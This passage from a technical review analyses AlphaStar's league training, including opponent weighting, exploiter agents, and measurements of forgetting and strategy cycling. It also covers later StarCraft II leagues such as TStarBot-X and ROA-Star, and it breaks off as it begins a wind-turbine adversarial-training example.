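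This is unsurprising given the rules. To be frozen before the timeout, a league exploiter has to beat every player in a league that grows to hundreds, and if the league contains strategy cycles, a policy that does this may not exist. A main exploiter has to beat main agents of all three races. If it wins 95% of its games against the Zerg agent but only 40% against the other two, it has found a real weakness, but training still won't freeze it until the timeout. The timeout thus lets partial exploits into the league, but it also lets in exploiters that found nothing, so the main agents need a way to avoid wasting games on those.

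### Prioritised fictitious self-play

As the league grows, uniform fictitious self-play spends more and more games on players that the learner beats almost every time. PFSP keeps an estimate of the learner's win rate against each frozen player and gives learner A an opponent B from the candidates C with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C]),

where f is a weighting function and the sum runs over all the candidates.

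The usual choice in AlphaStar is

f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p,

where x is the learner's win rate and p is a positive number. An opponent that the learner always beats gets no games, and one that always beats the learner gets the largest weight. A higher p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents, while a p close to zero brings the shares close to uniform for all opponents that still win sometimes.

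This weighting can waste games on opponents that are far too strong for the learner. For main exploiters and for main agents that are struggling, AlphaStar uses

f_var(x) = x(1 − x).

This function is largest at a win rate of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. It equals the variance of a result scored as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so it favours opponents against whom the outcome is most uncertain.

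Suppose a learner has three possible opponents and beats them in 95%, 60% and 20% of games. With p = 2, their weights under f_hard are 0.05² = 0.0025, 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.8² = 0.64. Dividing each by the total of 0.8025 gives the shares. Under f_var, the weights are 0.0475, 0.24 and 0.16:

| Learner's win rate | Uniform | (1 − x)^p, p = 1 | (1 − x)^p, p = 2 | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 4% | 0.3% | 11% |
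| 60% | 33% | 32% | 20% | 54% |
| 20% | 33% | 64% | 80% | 36% |

The journal article's main text describes weights proportional to the opponent's win rate, which corresponds to p = 1, but its methods section does not give a value for p. *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, from DI-engine, an open-source library that reimplements the league's rules, uses p = 2 for main agents and league exploiters.

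PFSP's weights can rise as well as fall as the estimated win rate changes, so they respond to forgetting, whereas the scores in OpenAI Five's sampler could only fall. If the learner's win rate against an old player drops from 95% to 20%, that player's weight with p = 2 rises from 0.0025 to 0.64, a factor of 256.

PFSP works only if its win-rate estimates stay up to date, and training games alone can't ensure that. If the estimated win rate against an old player is 100%, PFSP never schedules a game against it, and the learner could forget how to beat it without any training game revealing this. AlphaStar therefore used separate evaluation processes that continually played league members against each other to update the payoff table.

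### A rare exploit in a large pool

Training against a uniform mixture rewards the learner for its average win rate over the pool, which a single player hardly affects. Suppose the learner wins 70% of its games against 99 players in a pool of 100, but only 10% against the last player, which has an exploit. Its average win rate is still 69.4%.

Suppose the learner could defend against the exploit by scouting more, which would raise its win rate against that player to 60%. The extra scouting would use resources and lower its win rate against the other 99 players to 69%. Its average win rate would fall to 68.9%, so training against the uniform mixture would push the learner away from the defence. Without the defence, an opponent who knew the exploit could use it in every game and win nine out of ten.

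With PFSP and p = 2, the exploiting player has a weight of 0.81 and each of the others has 0.09, which gives the exploiting player 8.3% of the games instead of 1%. Against this mixture of opponents, the defence raises the average win rate from 65% to about 68%, so training now favours it.

The shares change as the learner improves. Once it wins 60% of its games against the exploit, that player's share drops to about 1.7%, and the defence then loses slightly more against other opponents than it gains against the exploit. Training therefore weakens the defence a little, which raises the share again. If the learner can trade smoothly between its win rates against the exploit and against other opponents, the two effects balance when it wins about 56% of games against the exploit. PFSP thus keeps the learner defending against the exploit, but not necessarily at full strength. Vinyals and colleagues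 describe this weighting as an approximation to maximising the learner's worst result rather than its average.

The 15% of games reserved for past main exploiters and forgotten players adds to this effect. In the example, PFSP over the whole league selects the opponent in half of a main agent's games, so the exploiting player appears in about 4% of the main agent's games this way. If that player is a past main exploiter and the only one still beating the main agent, it also gets most of the reserved 15%.

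### Deciding what an agent has forgotten

The journal article describes forgotten players only as past main players that the agent "can no longer beat" and gives the details in its pseudocode. DI-engine implements one possible rule for identifying these players, but it is not DeepMind's code, so DeepMind's own test may differ.

In this version, the program first checks whether any past main exploiter beats the learner, the main agent being trained, in more than a set share of games, apparently 70%. If one does, the learner plays a past main exploiter chosen by PFSP. If none does, the program picks one of the current main agents and checks its past versions. If the learner beats any of those versions in less than 70% of games, it plays one of them, again chosen by PFSP. Otherwise, it plays an ordinary self-play game. A single strong exploiter can therefore take up the reserved games and leave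 none for forgotten players, though both can still appear in the learner's other PFSP games.

The test for forgotten players doesn't distinguish a skill the learner has lost from one it never had. Suppose the learner's win rates against five past versions, from oldest to newest, are 95%, 90%, 80%, 65% and 50%. Steady improvement produces this pattern, because the newest versions are nearly as strong as the learner. But the win rates against the two newest versions are below 70%, so the test treats those versions as forgotten.

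DI-engine's file contains a function that would correct this, but its developers have disabled it. Starting with the newest, the function removes versions as long as the win rate falls from each version to the next. In the example, it would remove all five, so the learner has forgotten nothing. If the win rates were 95%, 90%, 60%, 80% and 65%, it would remove only the newest version. The 60% would remain, and it stands out because the learner does worse against that version than against the next one.

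### Human play as a source of diversity

The league's rules determine which opponents an agent meets, but they don't add strategies that no agent has found. Much of AlphaStar's initial variety came from human play. Before any reinforcement learning, DeepMind trained one network per race to predict a human player's action at each moment, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%.

The researchers also extracted a summary of the player's strategy, called z, from each recorded game. It contains the build order, which is the first 20 buildings and units in the order the player made them, and a list of the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. The network receives z as an extra input, so it can play many different openings depending on the z it gets. The researchers left z blank in a tenth of the training examples so that the network could also learn to play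 without it.

They then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. The resulting agents could build every unit in the game, varied their play from game to game and ranked above 84% of human players. This makes the Banshee plan and others like it much easier to discover, because the agent starts with some ability to carry out the whole sequence.

Reinforcement learning could still reduce this variety by concentrating on whichever strategies currently win. To counter this, DeepMind penalized each agent during training if its action probabilities differed from those of the network trained on human games. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two networks give every action the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. The penalty discourages agents from abandoning a human strategy entirely, even when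 that strategy isn't winning.

In some games, main agents are also rewarded for following a human strategy, given by a summary z drawn at random from the human data. One reward depends on the edit distance between the human's build order and the agent's, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. If the human built a Pylon, a Gateway, an Assimilator and a Cybernetics Core, and the agent built a second Gateway in place of the Assimilator, the distance is 1. Another reward depends on how many entries differ between their lists of units, buildings and upgrades. Each type of reward is active with a probability of 25%, and in other games the agent is free to choose its own strategy.

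This helps with forgetting independently of the opponent pool. A main agent has to keep practising openings it might otherwise drop, and in self-play its opponents have to keep responding to them. Each frozen copy can also play a range of openings, so it can provide more variety than a copy that always plays the same way.

Because of the human data, AlphaStar trained to play like people as well as to win. Each game scored +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and training added rewards and penalties that encouraged human-like play. An agent could therefore give up a few wins to stay closer to how people play.

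Human play may also limit what the exploiters can find. They start from it, return to it after each reset and receive the same penalty for departing from it. The adversary that beat KataGo played like a novice and won with a plan that almost never appears in ordinary games. An exploiter in AlphaStar's league would be less likely to discover a strategy that strange, so the league is probably better at finding weaknesses a human opponent might exploit than at finding others.

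### Twelve learning agents for 44 days

DeepMind ran the twelve learning agents in parallel for 44 days and ended with almost 900 players in the league. Each learning agent used 32 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, and played 16,000 games at a time. In total, the league used 384 TPUs and played 192,000 games at a time. The game itself ran on additional, ordinary processors.

All twelve agents had the same training set-up, so the nine exploiters used about three quarters of this computing power. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies the extra computation as the main drawback of having three types of agent. After training, DeepMind no longer needed the exploiters or the frozen players. The published AlphaStar uses one network for each race, whereas the January version drew its agents from a mixture. Each network runs on a single consumer graphics card.

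## AlphaStar: what the league measurements showed

To test the league, DeepMind ran short training experiments that each changed one part of the method, and analysed the players from the full 44-day run. In the short experiments, agents trained by plain self-play were almost as strong as those trained against the best mix of opponents, but did worse against their own past versions. In the full run, new main agents consistently beat old ones, and nearly all the strong strategy cycles involved exploiters.

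### The short experiments

Vinyals and colleagues ran these experiments on a single map, with only Protoss against Protoss games. They stopped training after 10 billion steps, which takes a little over two days at the speed they report, compared with roughly 190 billion steps for each learning agent in the full run. Unless an experiment tested a different setup, the league contained only main agents, which played half their games against themselves and half against past versions chosen by prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP).

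The researchers evaluated each trained agent by having it play 11,000 games against a fixed set of test agents. The set contained 17 agents trained to follow particular strategies, plus the first 20 main agents and first 20 league exploiters that the full league produced for Protoss. All the test agents came from AlphaStar's own training methods, though none were past versions of the agent being tested.

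The article gives two formulas for converting a rating gap into a win rate and treats them as roughly equal. A 400-point gap means a win rate of 73% under one formula and 84% under the other, compared with 91% on the usual chess scale.

### Choosing the opponents

The first experiment compared four ways of choosing opponents:

| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against any past version |
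|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

The last column is DeepMind's measure of forgetting. At each point in training, the researchers took the learner's win rate against each past version and kept the lowest, then averaged these minimums over the run.

The self-play agent's rating was only 21 points below the half-and-half mix's, which implies that the mix would win 51% or 52% of games between them. But the self-play agent typically lost more often than it won against at least one of its past versions. The other three agents typically won about 70% of games even against their most difficult past version.

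The self-play agent probably lost some ability to beat its past versions. A learner that had stopped improving would also score about 50% on this measure, or slightly less, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. That explanation is unlikely here, because the self-play agent ended up almost as strong as the half-and-half agent and so must have improved a great deal during the run.

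The measure doesn't show whether this was forgetting or cycling, since both can make a learner lose to an old version. The half-and-half agent's result suggests those losses were avoidable, because that agent became just as strong while beating its own past versions. However, each agent faced only its own past versions. To test directly whether the losses were avoidable, DeepMind could have trained a new agent against the self-play agent's past versions and checked whether it could beat them all.

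The two methods that trained only against past versions were much weaker, probably because none of their opponents improved along with the learner. Fictitious self-play finished 397 points below the half-and-half mix, so the mix would win between 73% and 84% of games between the two. In this experiment, most of the strength came from self-play, while training against past versions helped the learner keep beating its old opponents.

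The experiment was too short to show how the methods compare with a large opponent pool. If DeepMind saved a copy every 2 billion steps, as in the full league, each learner had only about five past versions by the end, while the full league grew to almost 900 players. With so few opponents, PFSP would have little advantage over sampling them uniformly. The article also reports no repeated runs, so it's unclear how much the results would vary by chance. The 25-point drop in self-play's lowest win rate is more convincing than its 21-point deficit in Elo.

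### Human data and strategic variety

DeepMind also tested how much AlphaStar depended on human games. An agent trained with reinforcement learning and no human data reached a rating of 149, below the game's built-in "very easy" bot at 418. An agent that only imitated humans reached 936. Reinforcement learning starting from that agent raised the rating to 1,020, and adding the penalty for departing from human play raised it to 1,400. Rewarding the agent for following human strategies raised it to 1,540, the same baseline as in the opponent experiment.

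The penalty alone therefore added 380 points, nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst ways of choosing opponents. The self-play agent in the opponent experiment apparently had both the penalty and the strategy rewards, but it still lost to past versions. The article doesn't report the lowest win rate against past versions for the human-data experiment, so the effect of human data on forgetting is unknown.

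Removing the limit on how quickly AlphaStar could act lowered its rating to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the agent may then have learned more precise unit control instead of varied strategies, but they don't test this explanation.

### Adding the exploiters

A second experiment added the exploiters to a league of main agents:

| League | Elo rating of the main agents | Relative population performance of the league |
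|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Together, the two kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating by 284 points. Main agents trained with both kinds should win 67% to 76% of games against those trained without exploiters.

Some of this gain may be specific to the test. Twenty of the 57 test agents were league exploiters, so main agents trained in a league with league exploiters had practiced against similar opponents. The larger leagues may also have used more computing power. If the limit of 10 billion steps applied to each learning agent, adding exploiters increased total training. Vinyals and colleagues don't report a comparison in which the extra computing power went to more main agents instead.

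Relative population performance, or RPP, compares two whole populations, A and B. Balduzzi and colleagues introduced it to avoid relying on averages, which depend on how many weak or similar players each population contains. Let P be the table of A's win rates against B. Each side chooses a mixture of its own players, and neither can do better by changing its mixture. If p and q are these equilibrium mixtures, then

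RPP(A, B) = pᵀ P q,

which is A's expected win rate when both sides use them. A value of 50% means that the populations are evenly matched.

For example, suppose A contains rock and paper, B contains rock and scissors, and a draw counts as half a win. Both populations do best by playing rock two thirds of the time, and A then wins 67% on average. Adding ten more copies of rock to either population doesn't change that 67%, but it would change the plain average of the table.

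The percentages in DeepMind's experiment are hard to interpret because the article doesn't name population B. The comparison probably used a population other than the three leagues. If the researchers had compared the leagues with one another and averaged the results, the three scores would average 50%, but they average about 34%. A score of 6% would be very poor against a league of similar strength but unsurprising against players from the full 44-day run.

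A larger league also has an advantage in RPP. Adding a player to A can't lower A's score against a fixed B, because the equilibrium mixture can leave the new player out. Czarnecki and colleagues use the corresponding fact in a proof, that enlarging B can't raise A's score. Exploiters could therefore raise a league's RPP by being included in the mixture, even if the main agents had learned nothing from them. The Elo ratings are better evidence that the main agents improved, since they cover only those agents.

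Vinyals and colleagues describe RPP as a measure of exploitability, but it covers only opponents in the chosen population, whereas exploitability as defined earlier covers any possible opponent. A league could score well on RPP and still lose to a strategy that neither population contains, as KataGo lost to the ring attack.

DeepMind also used RPP to compare PFSP more closely with fictitious self-play. Vinyals and colleagues reported that PFSP produced a stronger population and a less exploitable solution, and that its final agent did better against its own league. This supports PFSP over uniform sampling, but neither experiment with exploiters shows how well the main agents remembered their past opponents.

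### The equilibrium over the full league

For the full run, DeepMind computed a Nash equilibrium over all the players that existed at each point in training. Most of the weight went to recent players. For example, player 40 from one main agent entered the equilibrium when it joined the league on day 20, but newer agents had completely displaced it five days later.

The shift in weight towards recent players is good evidence that the league was making progress overall. If it had only been cycling through strategies, old players should have kept or regained substantial weight. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an old paper player is still just as useful after a new rock player joins.

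The equilibrium is less useful for detecting whether a particular agent has forgotten something. Suppose the newest main agent beats a recent one in 55% of games, the recent one beats an old one in 95%, and the old one beats the newest in 70%. The equilibrium gives the newest agent 64% of the weight, the recent one 29% and the old one only 7%. The newest agent has a serious weakness against the old one, but the mixture offsets it by including the recent agent, which usually beats the old one. The published AlphaStar used a single network for each race, so no other agent could offset such a weakness.

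The payoff table provides more direct evidence. Vinyals and colleagues show the Protoss-against-Protoss part of it and report that newer main agents consistently beat older main agents and exploiters. This is evidence against both widespread forgetting and cycling. A more precise test would be the final main agents' lowest win rate against any past version, as in the short experiments. DeepMind could have calculated this from the full table but didn't publish it.

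### Three million cycles

Vinyals and colleagues also counted the three-player strategy cycles in the full payoff table in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games. They found about 3 million cycles with at least one exploiter and about 200 with only main agents.

The difference partly reflects the number of players of each kind. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) analysed the same league and gives its size as 888 players. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) also uses the league's 888-by-888 table. Neither paper gives the number of main agents. If a main agent's player number 40 dates from day 20, each main agent added about two players a day. Over 44 days, that would make about 88 players for each of the three races, or 264 in total, and leave about 624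 exploiters.

A group of n players contains n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 possible groups of three. The cycle counts then compare as follows:

| | Only main agents | At least one exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Possible groups of three | 3.0 million | 113 million |
| Strong cycles found | about 200 | about 3,000,000 |
| Share of groups that form a cycle | 0.007%, or 1 in 15,000 | 2.6%, or 1 in 38 |

The raw counts differ by a factor of 15,000. After correcting for the number of players, a group with an exploiter is still about 400 times as likely to form a strong cycle as a group of main agents. The estimate of 264 main agents could be slightly low. The reported training speed gives about 285, which raises the factor to about 500. The number of players therefore explains only part of the gap.

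Chance in individual games is unlikely to explain the remaining gap. DeepMind used about 130 million games to analyse the league, or about 330 per pair if spread evenly. Over that many games, two equally strong players would be extremely unlikely to produce a 70% win rate.

The low count for main agents suggests that their training did not cycle strongly, but the 70% threshold leaves out weaker cycles. If A beats B in 95% of games, B beats C in 95%, and C beats A in 65%, the count excludes the cycle. Successive copies of the same main agent may also be too close in strength for one to beat another in 70% of games.

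The 200 cycles may come from only a few cases of a new main agent losing to an old one. Suppose an old version beats one saved 60 copies later. Each of the 59 versions in between completes a cycle if it beats the old version and loses to the new one, so four such upsets could account for all 200. The same total could also come from many separate upsets, which would suggest a broader problem.

The high count for exploiters is less worrying because they use narrow strategies that beat the main agents but lose to other players, which makes cycles likely. Czarnecki and colleagues say that the league's cycles began to emerge as exploiters joined it. They also say that the league's earliest players look almost as if they were trying to lose, because later agents trained to beat them and the early players never learned to respond.

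Omidshafiei and colleagues grouped players with similar results and found a broadly similar pattern. The weakest groups came from early training, another consisted mainly of specialised exploiters, and the strongest contained main agents and league exploiters, with the main agents generally ahead. They place the league among games with a strong transitive part. When they removed the weakest groups, they found a series of progressively stronger agents and one outlier that clearly beat several of the groups. They don't say what kind of agent the outlier was, so it could be an exploiter, which is trained to find weaknesses in other agents.

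### Why the main exploiters did worse

The main exploiters' Elo ratings fell over the full run. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents became more robust. The main agents would naturally become more robust as they learned to cover weaknesses the exploiters found, but there are other explanations for the falling ratings.

The exploiters' task got harder during the run, but they got no more time for it. A main exploiter has at most 4 billion steps between resets to find a weakness, which by the end of the run was about 2% of the steps each main agent had taken. The adversary that beat KataGo used up to 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, though it had to learn from scratch. A failed exploiter therefore shows that a weakness was hard to find within that limit, but doesn't rule one out.

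The learning algorithm also affects which weaknesses an exploiter can find. DeepMind tested the algorithm by training agents against a fixed mixture of the first ten Protoss league exploiters. Agents trained with the full algorithm reached an average win rate of 82%. The rate was 22% when the algorithm had no access during training to the opponent's observations, which helped it estimate how well a game was going. So an exploiter can fail because its training is inefficient, even if its target has a serious weakness.

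The Elo ratings also measure a main exploiter's success only indirectly. DeepMind rated every player against the entire league, but a main exploiter trains only against main agents. A main exploiter that beat all three main agents and lost to every other player would get a low rating, even though it had done what it was trained to do. Its win rate against the main agents at that time would be more informative.

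*TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes a later StarCraft II league, examines AlphaStar's payoff table and concludes that main exploiters could rarely catch up with the main agents as training went on. It argues that the exploiters' computing power could have been better used elsewhere. This supports the claim that the exploiters became less successful, but the paper treats the decline as a flaw in the league's design. The two interpretations are compatible, since the main agents may have become more robust and the exploiters' time limit may also have become too short.

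### Seventeen held-out strategies

DeepMind also tested the main agents against the 17 strategies mentioned earlier, such as a cannon rush or early flying units. The opponents were validation agents, trained in separate leagues without exploiters, that each followed a fixed human strategy. A main agent counted as beating a strategy if it won more than 80 of 160 games. The main agents beat a steadily larger share of the strategies as training went on.

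The captions in both the journal article and the preprint by Vinyals and colleagues almost certainly reverse this measure, describing it as the share of validation agents that beat the main agents. A rise would then mean that the main agents were getting worse, but the main text reports that they improved, and the graph's label reads "Validation strategies beaten".

The result is useful because the main agents did not train against these particular opponents. However, the strategies were not entirely new, since the main agents also learned from human games and were rewarded for following human strategies. The test therefore shows that they got better against familiar kinds of play, but it doesn't show that they could handle something as unusual as the ring attack in Go.

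It's also only a rough test of forgetting. A main agent could learn to beat one strategy while losing the ability to beat another, leaving the total unchanged. The agent could also drop from 150 wins to 90 against a strategy and still count as beating it. Win rates over time for each of the 17 strategies would reveal such losses.

### Games against humans

DeepMind tested the final agents on Battle.net, the game's official online service, which matches players of similar skill. AlphaStar used anonymous accounts, and each race played 30 games against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment:

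| AlphaStar's race | Battle.net rating | Games won | Ranked players with a lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 99.76% |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, the highest league on the service. The network that only imitated humans had an average rating of 3,699. The final agents' ratings are uncertain because 30 games is a small sample. Under the rating formula that DeepMind used, the standard error is roughly 130 to 160 points, so chance could explain the gap between Protoss and Terran, but not the much larger gain over imitation alone.

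These games are good evidence of AlphaStar's strength against opponents who haven't prepared for it. Vinyals and colleagues state that they "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". The anonymous accounts prevented people from seeking out AlphaStar and trying the same plan again. The researchers stopped an earlier test, halfway through training, because AlphaStar's anonymity had been compromised after 50 games. For the final test, they spread the games over several accounts.

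AlphaStar's win rates against players with different ratings closely followed what the rating system predicted, as human players' results did. If much weaker players could easily stumble on a way to beat AlphaStar, it should have lost to them more often than predicted. This is some evidence against an obvious weakness, but a weakness that takes practice or study to exploit could easily go unnoticed in 90 games.

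### Which results bear on cycling and forgetting

The results differ in how directly they address the two problems:

| Measurement | Cycling | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest win rate against past versions, short runs | Relevant, but can't separate it from forgetting | Most direct test, but only over a short run |
| Equilibrium over all players, full run | Good evidence against cycling by the league as a whole | Weak evidence about any single agent |
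| Results and cycles among main agents, full run | Strong evidence against large, frequent cycles | Good evidence against widespread forgetting |
| Cycles involving exploiters | Shows cycles in the league, not in the main agents' progress | Not a test |
| Elo and RPP with exploiters added | Not a test | Not a test |
| Main exploiters' falling ratings | Not a test | Not a test |
| 17 held-out strategies | Not a direct test | Weak evidence, since the total can hide individual losses |
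| Battle.net ratings | Not a test | Not a test |

The evidence that AlphaStar's main agents avoided serious cycling comes mainly from the payoff table and equilibrium of the full 44-day run, while the evidence that past opponents reduced forgetting comes mainly from the short experiment. DeepMind did not repeat the full run without the exploiters or the opponent pool, so its results don't show how much either contributed to the run's stability.

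## Later leagues with less computing power

Few groups can run a league at AlphaStar's scale. When researchers rebuilt it with less hardware, training against past versions still worked, and main agents kept beating their predecessors. But the exploiters had less training between resets, which left them too weak to threaten the main agents. Most later changes to the league were meant to fix this.

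### A scaled-down copy

Researchers at Tencent built TStarBot-X, which plays only Zerg against Zerg on a single map. They first copied AlphaStar's arrangement, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. AlphaStar generated game steps 73 times as fast as TStarBot-X and trained on them 30 times as fast. The ratios differ because TStarBot-X used each step about five times in training and AlphaStar used each step twice. AlphaStar also had to learn three races and four maps, so these ratios overstate the gap.

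According to *TStarBot-X*, the agents kept improving but the league lost its variety. In several repeated runs, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, a rush with Zerglings or a push with Roaches. An earlier version of the paper tracks the units that the whole league built. After five days, the players mainly used five types, and the others had gradually disappeared. A 20-day run with an older network ended with a similar mix.

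This narrowing is different from cycling and forgetting, since the main agent still beat its past versions, but it makes blind spots more likely.

The Tencent researchers blame the exploiters' lack of time. At TStarBot-X's speed, a main exploiter would have needed more than ten days, instead of about one, to reach AlphaStar's limit of 4 billion steps. With less training time between resets, the exploiters could hardly catch up with a main agent that never resets, and the gap grew as training went on. They also restarted from a weaker network, trained to imitate human play, which sometimes lost to Platinum-level players. AlphaStar's equivalent network ranked at Diamond, one level higher.

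The choice of race may explain part of the problem. In its Zerg-against-Zerg games with humans, the full-scale AlphaStar also built only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens. Good play in this match-up may not need many kinds of unit, or a single policy may be hard to keep varied without the other races.

### Exploiters that keep their progress

The researchers added three kinds of exploiter, all of which can train against the main agent. They differ in where they restart:

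| New role | Starting point after a reset |
|---|---|
| Specific exploiter | A network trained further on human games that feature one unit or strategy |
| Evolutionary exploiter | Its own past copy with the highest win rate against the main agent |
| Adaptive evolutionary exploiter | Its own past copy that wins 20–50% of games against the main agent, or an imitation network if there is none |

If several copies qualify, the adaptive version continues from the one closest to 50%. It excludes copies that a later exploiter has already continued from, so it can develop several strategies in parallel.

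In trials, always continuing from the strongest copy could add several similar, strong exploiters to the league in quick succession, which abruptly changed the main agent's estimates of its chances of winning. The final 57-day run therefore used eight adaptive exploiters. Six started from specialised networks, one worked like a main exploiter, and one worked like a league exploiter.

Even one strong exploiter can distort the main agent's play. For a while, TStarBot-X's main agent built anti-aircraft defences whenever it saw an opponent wall off its base, before it had seen any aircraft. It had learned to do this against a then-successful exploiter that built a wall followed by early flying units, but the same response could waste resources against other opponents who built walls.

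The league exploiters' contribution is unclear. The earlier version of *TStarBot-X* left them out because they couldn't compete with the main agent and faced a mix of opponents similar to the main agent's. It suggested, without testing it, that extra fictitious self-play by the main agent would work about as well.

They also changed how the main agent learned. Hand-written rules encouraged it to use certain counters, such as preparing anti-air units after seeing enemy aircraft. A separate penalty kept its play in the first four minutes close to that of a copy of itself from about 12 hours earlier.

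The researchers ran four leagues for a week each on the same hardware. The first was the AlphaStar copy, the second used the new exploiters, the third added the rules, and the fourth added the penalty. They compared the leagues by relative population performance (RPP), as DeepMind had done. The new exploiters clearly raised the main agents' RPP but raised the whole league's only slightly. The rules added a little more. The penalty greatly improved the RPP of both the main agents and the whole league, even though it had nothing to do with the choice of opponents.

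RPP doesn't show whether a main agent became more robust or just stronger, because it can rise when the agent fixes its worst weakness or when it improves equally against every opponent. *TStarBot-X* reports no lowest win rates for the four leagues, so the experiment is evidence that the new exploiters help train better main agents, but it doesn't show how much harder those agents were to exploit.

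The long run gives better evidence about forgetting. On its last day, the main agent won more than half its games against each of the 583 players the league had produced, except a few recent exploiters. However, this test wouldn't reveal a drop from 95% to 55% against an old opponent, and there was no equally long league without the new exploiters for comparison.

TStarBot-X also won 35 of 36 games against four human players, two at Grandmaster level and two at Master, the level below. Like AlphaStar's first version, it did not have to move a camera around the map. These games are evidence that it was strong, but each player had at most 13 games in which to find a weakness.

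StarCraft Commander (SCC), a Terran program by another group, differs from AlphaStar in several ways. Its developers filtered the human games, compressed the network and branched off new main agents to learn particular strategies. It played about as well as professionals, but without AlphaStar's limit on how fast it could act. *TStarBot-X* notes that SCC's differences from AlphaStar haven't been thoroughly assessed, so SCC's results can't be credited to its league.

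### Giving each exploiter a strategy

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make each exploiter's search more focused. Their program, ROA-Star, plays Protoss against Protoss on a single map. It trained for 50 days in a league of one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The four agents together processed about 44,000 steps per second, roughly a fourteenth of the rate in AlphaStar's league. The main exploiter had at most 400 million steps between resets, a tenth of AlphaStar's limit.

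AlphaStar's exploiters could search for any winning strategy. ROA-Star's exploiters do this after only 20% of resets. After the other 80%, an exploiter gets one of 193 strategies taken from human games and keeps it until the next reset.

After 30% of resets, the exploiter starts as a copy of the current main agent and plays a strategy that already works well for that agent. The exploiter then doesn't have to catch up with the main agent, so it can use all its training to play that strategy better, for example by improving how it controls its units.

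After the remaining 50%, it starts from the imitation network and learns a strategy that the main agent rarely carries out correctly. AlphaStar rewarded agents for following human strategies, but an agent could score well while skipping the one building that the strategy depended on. ROA-Star instead rewards each correct item until the first mistake, then trains the network towards the item it should have built.

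Huang and colleagues tested this on six rarely used strategies. With AlphaStar's reward, the exploiter never built the last item on the list. With the new method, it built that item in 50–80% of the games in which it had built all the earlier ones. This makes plans like the Banshee attack easier to discover.

ROA-Star also trains all its agents to respond to what the opponent is doing. A separate network, trained on human games, predicts the opponent's hidden units, buildings and research. The agent uses this network's internal summary as an extra input, and earns a reward when its scouting makes the predictions more accurate.

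To test these changes, the researchers built their own copy of AlphaStar and trained it with the same computing power as ROA-Star. Every pair of players met 100 times in the full comparison:

| Main agent tested | Opponents | Average win rate | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar copy, 10 days | All players in both leagues | 70.2% | 1% |
| ROA-Star, 10 days | All players in both leagues | 84.1% | 44% |
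| AlphaStar copy, 5 days | Four fixed strategies | 43.5% | 22% |
| AlphaStar copy with opponent prediction and scouting reward, 5 days | Four fixed strategies | 56.5% | 52% |

In the full comparison, the average win rate rose by 14 points and the lowest by 43. The fixed-strategy test shows that better scouting can also raise the lowest win rate. The largest gain in that test was against an attack with Stalkers, where the win rate rose from 22% to 52%.

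The exploiters were tested separately in further five-day runs. Giving them random human strategies made the main agent more robust, and ROA-Star's way of choosing strategies helped more. The opponents in this test were main agents from the different runs, so it is weaker evidence of how well the agent handles unusual attacks.

The size of the gain in the full comparison is uncertain. ROA-Star had trained against many of the exploiters that used its unusual strategies, while the AlphaStar copy had never played them. The copy also faced ROA-Star's main agents, which were stronger overall, so its 1% result may not come from a narrow exploit. A fairer test would use exploiters from a third league or train a new exploiter against each frozen main agent, as researchers did with KataGo, but Huang and colleagues report neither.

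The falling ratings of AlphaStar's main exploiters are weak evidence that its main agents had become hard to exploit. In the experiment, the exploiters in the AlphaStar copy also did worse against the main agent over time, yet some player in the two leagues beat that agent in 99% of their games. The agent still had serious weaknesses while its own exploiters were failing.

### Repeated games against professionals

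Huang and colleagues also tested ROA-Star against people who could study how it played over repeated games, which AlphaStar's anonymous online games did not test. Three professional Protoss players each played it 20 times, in two sessions a week apart. They could watch replays during breaks, and the researchers encouraged them to try different strategies to find weaknesses.

ROA-Star played 20 games against each player, winning 12 against Cyan and ten each against Jieshi and MacSed. Its win rates fell as the players learned more about it. It was ahead of all three in the opening best-of-five, so it won at most seven of the remaining 15 games against each of Jieshi and MacSed. The researchers conclude that nobody found a strategy that could beat it continuously. That conclusion is reasonable, but the players were still improving against it, and 20 games is too few to show how far its win rates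 would have fallen.

A fourth professional, herO, then ranked second in the world among Protoss players, lost one best-of-three match 0–2 and won another 2–1.

Huang and colleagues also found, in AlphaStar's published games against humans, that Grandmaster players had easily beaten it with uncommon plans such as the cannon rush. They blame AlphaStar's poor scouting. The cannon rush was one of DeepMind's 17 test strategies, yet AlphaStar remained vulnerable to some human versions of it.

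### Discarding or keeping old adversaries

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) compares opponent schemes outside games, using two simulated wind turbines. A turbine slows the wind behind it, so turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind can steer this slower air past the next one and raise the total power. A controller was trained to do this while an adversary added false readings to the sensors, within fixed limits, to reduce the power. The controller's reward was its percentage gain over turbines that simply face the wind, and the adversary's reward was the negative of that.

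Quick and colleagues tried three schemes:

- **Arms race:** each new controller trains only against the latest adversary.
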